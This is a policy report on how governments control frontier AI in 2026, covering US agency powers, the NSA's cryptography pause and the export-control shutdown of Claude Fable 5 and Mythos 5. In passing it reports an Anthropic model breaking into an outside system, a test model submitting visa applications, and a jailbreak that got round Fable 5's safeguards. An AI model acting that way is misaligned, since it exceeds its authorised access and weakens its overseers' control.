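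Chips are a much harder problem. The Commission wants to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and for now most of the new centres would have to use Nvidia chips. Europe could therefore become less dependent on American cloud companies while buying more American chips. If Washington stopped exports, chips already in European data centres would keep working. Europe would be at risk only when it needed repairs or the next generation of chips, so it would have time to respond. The EU could also use ASML as a bargaining tool, but the Netherlands decides on the company's export licences and has restricted sales to China under American pressure. Europe therefore meets only one of Farrell and Newman's two conditions, since it has the central point but no single authority that is ready to use it.

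Britain's answer includes a plan for a national model. Public services could fall back on it if a foreign company withdrew, and the government could decide what data to train it on and when to change it. Building it would also teach people in Britain how large models work, which would help Britain judge the foreign systems it buys. Like the European plans, it would probably rely on foreign hardware. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of Britain's most powerful computers for AI research, runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips. A national model would also struggle to keep up with the most advanced models, because the leading companies spend far more on successive models than Britain could spend on one.

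Regional models can serve people whom global products serve badly. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre leads with partners across Latin America, uses regional texts to improve its coverage of local history, law and ways of speaking. SEA-LION, from Singapore's national AI programme, does the same for Southeast Asian languages that American developers have often neglected. A government can also keep the weights of these models and run them without a foreign company's permission.

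Regional AI models offer only limited independence from foreign technology. Latam-GPT builds on Meta's open Llama model, and its developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. SEA-LION began to move away from American base models in November 2025, when its developers released a version built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Being able to change suppliers helps because neither Washington nor Beijing could then stop the project alone. But under China's draft rules, an open-source release of restricted technology would need a licence, even if that licence were granted automatically. SEA-LION's developers could keep the version of Qwen they already have, but Beijing would have a procedure for delaying or refusing the release of the next one.

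## Which US agencies now decide on advanced AI?

A foreign government that relies on an American model also depends on the American officials who can restrict it. At the start of 2026, most of those officials worked in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency whose main job is to promote economic growth. Commerce ran the government's AI testing unit and issued export licences. During the year, President Trump gave much of this work to the Treasury, the Director of National Intelligence (who oversees the spy agencies) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Commerce lost its lead on testing, but its export controls became more important.

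### A testing unit without powers

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff test models for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and biology, and compare Chinese models with American ones.

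Developers give CAISI their models under voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI, a civilian body, therefore already had much of the access that Trump would ask security agencies to arrange in his order a month later, in June.

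CAISI's position was weaker than this suggests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, a third of it from a loan. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. No law requires companies or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings.

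### The dispute over who tests

While Trump was considering an order on AI security, his officials fought over who should evaluate models. A plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role set Commerce officials against national security aides in what one anonymous source called a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

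Horizon, which places technical experts in government, gives more detail in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, reportedly delayed an earlier version. The result looks like a compromise in which the security agencies won control of the tests and the opponents of regulation made sure companies could decline them.

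A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI continue and, where possible, publish (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His argument was partly about China. CAISI had publicly described security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and businesses could use that information to avoid unsafe products, whereas a classified report would have reached only officials.

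Transformer also reports that the administration stopped the publications in June, though its sources said that testing and research went on as before.

### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST is only one of several bodies that the three agencies must consult.

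The NSA director makes the decisive judgement, but the order's wording leaves some doubt about what he decides. One sentence mentions the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results with developers, and the next gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Horizon takes this to mean whether a particular model is covered, while Budd took it to mean when to share results. Grammatically, it could also mean where to set the threshold. He may well decide all three in practice, and the order requires him only to consult other officials first.

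The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless the model was also good at hacking.

Developers can then join a voluntary framework. They can ask whether a model they are building counts as covered, let officials examine a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners that will get it early. Officials get access for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Public release may come much later. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. Because the banks get the model after officials do, they will start repairing their software later if the company waits for a slow government test.

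Under another clause, nothing in this section of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model cannot sue on the basis of the order. The company may also never see the test its model failed.

The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. Models like Anthropic's Mythos find flaws much faster than people repair them, and several organisations may scan the same program and send its maintainers the same reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scans, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. It will probably accumulate a list of serious unfixed flaws. The NSA, which the Treasury must consult, defends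 against such flaws but also uses them for spying, and the order contains no rule against exploiting flaws it learns about there.

The Treasury was an unexpected choice, because it had done little on AI before 2026. But it is responsible for protecting the financial system, and Horizon describes Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as one of the most active officials on AI since Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement.

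CISA received much of the practical work. It issues binding instructions to civilian agencies on their cyber defences and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including covered models. Its staff is depleted, and the agency was on its third acting director when Horizon wrote in June.

### How voluntary is the framework?

Outsiders can't inspect a classified benchmark, so what they know about the order's effects comes mostly from journalists. Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it, with CAISI only peripherally involved. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory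 regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so the scale is hard to judge, but the delay to GPT-5.6 fits his account.

The clause on licensing does not stop the administration from doing this. It limits only how officials may interpret one section of the order, and a later clause preserves all the powers agencies already have by law. Commerce used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order. Other companies saw this and have good reason to agree to a request they could legally refuse, especially if they also sell to the government.

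VandeHei approves of the government's cooperation with the companies. He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis, which probably underrates CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The NSA has far more people and knows which flaws foreign attackers use, while CAISI has more experience with the companies' models. The two agencies already work together on evaluations through the NSA's AI Security Center.

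OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. They have a commercial reason to prefer this, since foreign customers may distrust a model that an American spy agency examined before release. But there is also a reason unrelated to their business, which is that an agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills itself has a conflict of interest when it decides who else may have them.

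Outsiders can't easily judge how good CAISI's own work is. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that Britain's AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found little, or the companies may have kept its findings private.

### The memorandum on military and intelligence use

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a plan to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source products, and ensure the systems are robust and controllable. The memorandum is addressed to the secretaries of state, the Treasury, war and energy, among others, but not to the secretary of commerce (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*,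 2026).

Under Biden, NIST had been the main route for testing frontier models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the security agencies will now build their own benchmarks, testing methods and test range, and write their requirements into contracts. Horizon sets out who does what:

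- The NSA's AI Security Center helps willing companies probe their models for weaknesses, vet staff and protect data centres. It also helps them resist distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.
- The Energy Department, whose laboratories have supercomputers and classified sites, is to commission secure computing facilities and the test range.
- The Director of National Intelligence leads the collection of intelligence on foreign AI.
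- The State Department helps write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI.

Nguyen sees the memorandum as a response to dependence. The government did not build the leading models and cannot copy them, so it tries to control them through contracts. A supplier may not disable, degrade or substantially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The test is a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). This wording gives agency heads plenty of discretion.

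Both rules respond to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

Commanders have strong reasons to object to a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation, but those reasons don't settle who decides which uses are lawful. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance, but if the executive alone interprets "unlawful", the prohibition restrains it very little. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into law. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of giving "lip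 service" to constitutional rights.

### The accord and the task force

The administration then turned to the companies' own safety practices. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

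*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

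A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Clayton has three vice chairs, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Emil Michael is a defence undersecretary, Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, in 2025.

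The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". But no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so for now the warning relies on pressure the government can already apply, for example through contracts and export controls.

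Michael is to build the system through which companies give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). This could close a gap, since Anthropic did not discover until August that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. It also lets a defence official shape what companies report, and he may be more interested in attacks than in accidents that harm ordinary users.

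The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. This may mean the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. Its members include Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, so if the council writes the report, a company that signed the accord will help assess the risks.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary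 and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The dates are still useful because legislators and journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor.

### The NSA and research on encryption

The NSA's influence over the companies became most visible in a December dispute about mathematics. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering the primes from the product can take impractically long. Someone who found a faster way to reverse these calculations could read messages protected by them, including any that a spy agency copied years ago and kept.

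In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in part of the mathematics behind current encryption while testing unreleased models. VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA's next step is disputed. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request to pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA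 says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back against such accounts on 8 December. The agency might not regard a pause in one narrow field as slowing AI, so they could still be accurate.

The government's public warnings also differed. On 2 December, three agencies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, because a card payment needs protection only briefly, while a spy's name may need it for decades.

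In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries. They had reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They named no affected algorithm and did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. This suggests that they would resist a long pause.

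Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner, had made this argument a day earlier in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to protect their systems but objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field, though her argument reflects how cryptographers have long worked.

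The case for a pause is nevertheless reasonable. The companies are responsible for their own security, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Defenders also already know that they need to move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the official US standards for it. Defenders would therefore learn less than usual from further attacks on the old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will probably take longer, and a stolen attack would do the most damage before they finish.

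The case is much weaker for research on the new systems, because everyone will soon depend on them. On 30 November Anthropic published findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind one of the main kinds of post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser explains that the new attack works only on certain lattices and would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist. Engineers still want to learn of such weaknesses before they move the world's banks and hospitals to the new systems. It is unclear from public accounts whether the NSA distinguished between the two kinds of research.

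The NSA has a stake here because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A small team that coordinates with the NSA would tell it first about weaknesses the agency might want to exploit. But the NSA publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, which its foreign targets can also adopt, and this is some evidence that it put defence first in this case.

### What could Congress change?

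Trump made most of these arrangements by order or by agreement, so he or a later president could undo them as easily. Congress could give them a firmer legal basis. Transformer describes two proposals from the summer of 2026 that would strengthen CAISI.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill could not raise funding further because a procedural rule holds such bills to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. It would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. The law would protect CAISI from a hostile White House better than a presidential order could, but it would not by itself require anyone to follow CAISI's findings.

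The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Leading companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This is still stricter than the accord, under which companies hire auditors that no public body has approved.

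The draft stalled because it would also have overridden state AI laws, more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of a version that gives CAISI more money and leaves the states more freedom. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

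Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's duty to promote growth may conflict with safety. Moving it to the War Department would bring CAISI closer to secret intelligence, but CAISI would then share a department with the NSA, and the government would lose much of its civilian check on the NSA's judgement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until an AI system frightens or hurts people, and that Congress might then strengthen CAISI quickly.

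### Gains and losses by agency

The table applies four tests to the main US bodies as of December 2026: access; penalties; expertise and money; and whether the White House, other agencies and companies act on the body's judgements. Within one government, the last test takes the place of acceptance by states.

| Body | Access to models and information | Power to impose penalties | Expertise and money | Acceptance by others |
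|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Large gain: early access to covered models and reports of new discoveries | No new formal power, but companies have reason to heed its requests | Already strong, with a larger role in helping companies | Large gain, though parts of industry prefer a civilian tester |
| Treasury | Gain: reports of software flaws through the clearinghouse | No new power under the order | Strong on banking, little experience of AI | Gain, largely through Bessent |
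| CAISI (Commerce) | Keeps its testing agreements but loses its lead | None | Skilled but small, with about $15 million a year | Loss: its tests have had little effect on decisions |
| Export-control bureau (Commerce) | No role in the June order or NSPM-11 | Gain: it can now restrict a model as well as chips | Mainly experienced with hardware | Uncertain, because White House aides influence its main decisions |
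| CISA | Gain: shares responsibility for the classified benchmark | Can bind civilian agencies but not AI companies | Loss of about a third of its staff | Weakened by a lack of stable leadership |
| Director of National Intelligence | Gain: leads on foreign AI and chairs the body that will oversee incident reports | None of its own over AI companies | Can draw on the NSA and other spy agencies | Gain: six companies agreed to the task force's deadlines |
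| Energy Department | Some gain through classified laboratories and the planned test range | None | Strong in science and computing | Possible new home for some of CAISI's work |

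## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two AI models show?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export controls against two of the world's most capable AI models, and both went offline for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. At worst, a way round Fable 5's safeguards could give any customer the hacking capabilities that Anthropic reserved for those partners.

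### From the order to the return of access

The trouble began about a day before the order. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A customer's lawsuit later alleged that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.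 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone but kept its older models online.

Over the weekend the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. According to a Reuters report of 15 June, the letter's stated reason was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (relayed by Kim, 2026, in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

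Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Releasing Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards, makes sense if the main worry is who uses the model.

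On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming work. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks promptly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

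Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An executive order four weeks earlier had avoided requiring approval before release, but the administration had now used export law to get something very close to compulsory approval for models already released.

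### Is a prompt an export?

Suppose a Canadian lawyer in Montreal asks Fable 5 to check a contract. The model processes her request on a server in Virginia and sends back text, but its weights never leave the server. Has Anthropic exported anything to Canada?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Regulations under the Act let Commerce privately inform a company by letter that a certain transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but that the breadth of the Anthropic directive was unprecedented.

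Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the use of the second provision odd because the order applied to all foreign nationals, including the lawyer in Montreal.

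The deemed-export rule also covers releases inside the United States. Showing technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the lawyer moved to Boston on a work visa and an engineer there showed her the secret design of a radar chip, the law would treat this as sending the design to Canada.

For users in the United States, the question is therefore whether an answer from Fable 5 "releases" the model. The Harvard essay argues that it probably doesn't. Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. The lawyer sees advice on her contract, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

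Commerce's best reply is that rivals could copy the model from its answers by distillation, so access might gradually give away the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly work out the source code from it. If providing object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why providing answers should count as one because of distillation.

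Commerce's past practice also suggests that it lacks authority over remote use of software. Mayer Brown cites opinions that the export bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and still has on its website, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the bureau regulate such use, and Commerce would have little need for the bill if it already had that power.

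The order had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's own staff, because a foreign engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could also count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might cover help with a missile part, though not a contract review. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular kinds of answer, and its legal basis looks weak for ordinary customers.

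No court has ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the suit when access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another company, and if it again withdrew the order within weeks, a court might not rule on that order either.

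### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how that dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

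On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

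A supply chain risk here means a supplier whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon based its designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions she reviewed. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

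A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

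Both cases depend partly on the fact that nobody can inspect a model's reasoning. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, 2026). At the Washington hearing in May, two judges suggested that unpredictable tools and an untrusted vendor were enough reason to exclude Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). But every frontier model is opaque, so on this argument the outcome depends on whether officials trust the company.

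Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people planning operations. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but it doesn't justify making a defence contractor stop using Claude for unrelated work.

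### Retaliation or a real security concern?

Because of this history, many people suspected the June order was another punishment. Two days after the order, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune (2026)). Rasser adds that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex".

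The order also singled out one company. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found, according to Amazon's report. That report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. Commerce restricted none of these other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the cybersecurity experts who wrote to oppose the order made much the same point.

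The evidence for a real concern is at least as good. Amazon, a Glasswing partner with no known part in the Pentagon's quarrel, raised the alarm. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown, which doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that the public record gives some factual support to fears about foreign military intelligence. On 26 June another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

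Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerns what Trump and Hegseth did in February and March, so it doesn't settle why Lutnick acted in June. A real concern probably prompted the order, since officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to lift it after 18 days. Hostility may still explain why the government acted so abruptly and told the company so little, though fear that foreign spies were about to get Mythos-level skills might also explain the haste. In either case, Rasser is right that the government had no trusted procedure for checking Amazon's claim and so took one company's word over another's.

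### What allied governments could do at Evian

The order cut off America's allies as completely as its adversaries. European leaders had a chance to object at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where they met Trump, Amodei and representatives of other AI companies. President Emmanuel Macron also met Amodei separately. But RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The companies spoke about collaboration and regulation, and news emerged that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. Trump said after the meeting that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. RUSI regards the Europeans' presence as an attempt to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

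They had little to bargain with. Only the US government could grant a licence, and it gave the first exemptions to American organisations. The EU AI Office has powers to examine models, but these don't oblige an American company to serve Europeans against the orders of its own government. A company's promise to resist wouldn't have helped much either. After the US tariff announcements of 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its operations in Europe, but a company with 90 minutes to comply has to switch off the service before it can challenge the order.

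### Who had influence over the decision?

Commerce, a trade department, held the decisive legal power, even though other bodies were better informed. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the testers together spent thousands of hours on the work. The institute had access and expertise but no say when Washington withdrew the model. Commerce's own testing unit, CAISI, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both the original and the improved versions are "extraordinarily strong", yet a single report from Amazon led Commerce to act. Amazon's influence came from its own research and its chief executive's access to the Treasury secretary.

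No international body took part in imposing or lifting the order. Export licensing is a national power, and a foreign hospital or bank that lost access to Fable 5 had no international body to appeal to. The executive order's voluntary testing framework was ten days old and played no visible role either.

The Commerce Department's power was also wider in practice than it was formally. Its rule barred only foreign users, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The shutdown took effect within hours because the models run on servers that Anthropic controls. The department had no comparable way to switch off Kimi K2.7, although according to Anthropic that model could reproduce the same demonstration.

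## Who holds authority over AI in the EU, Britain and China?

Other governments could not lift the US order against Fable 5, but they control what AI companies may offer on their own territory. The EU has given much of that authority to a market regulator, Britain relies on a testing institute without legal powers, and China has put its internet regulator in charge.

### How the EU's AI Act sorts AI

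The AI Act resembles EU laws on product safety. It bans a few practices and lets companies sell high-risk systems if they manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the systems meet the requirements. A system can be high-risk because it protects people's safety in a regulated product, such as a lift, or because the Act lists its use, as with hiring, credit scoring and border control. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mainly requires disclosure, and it imposes no special duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

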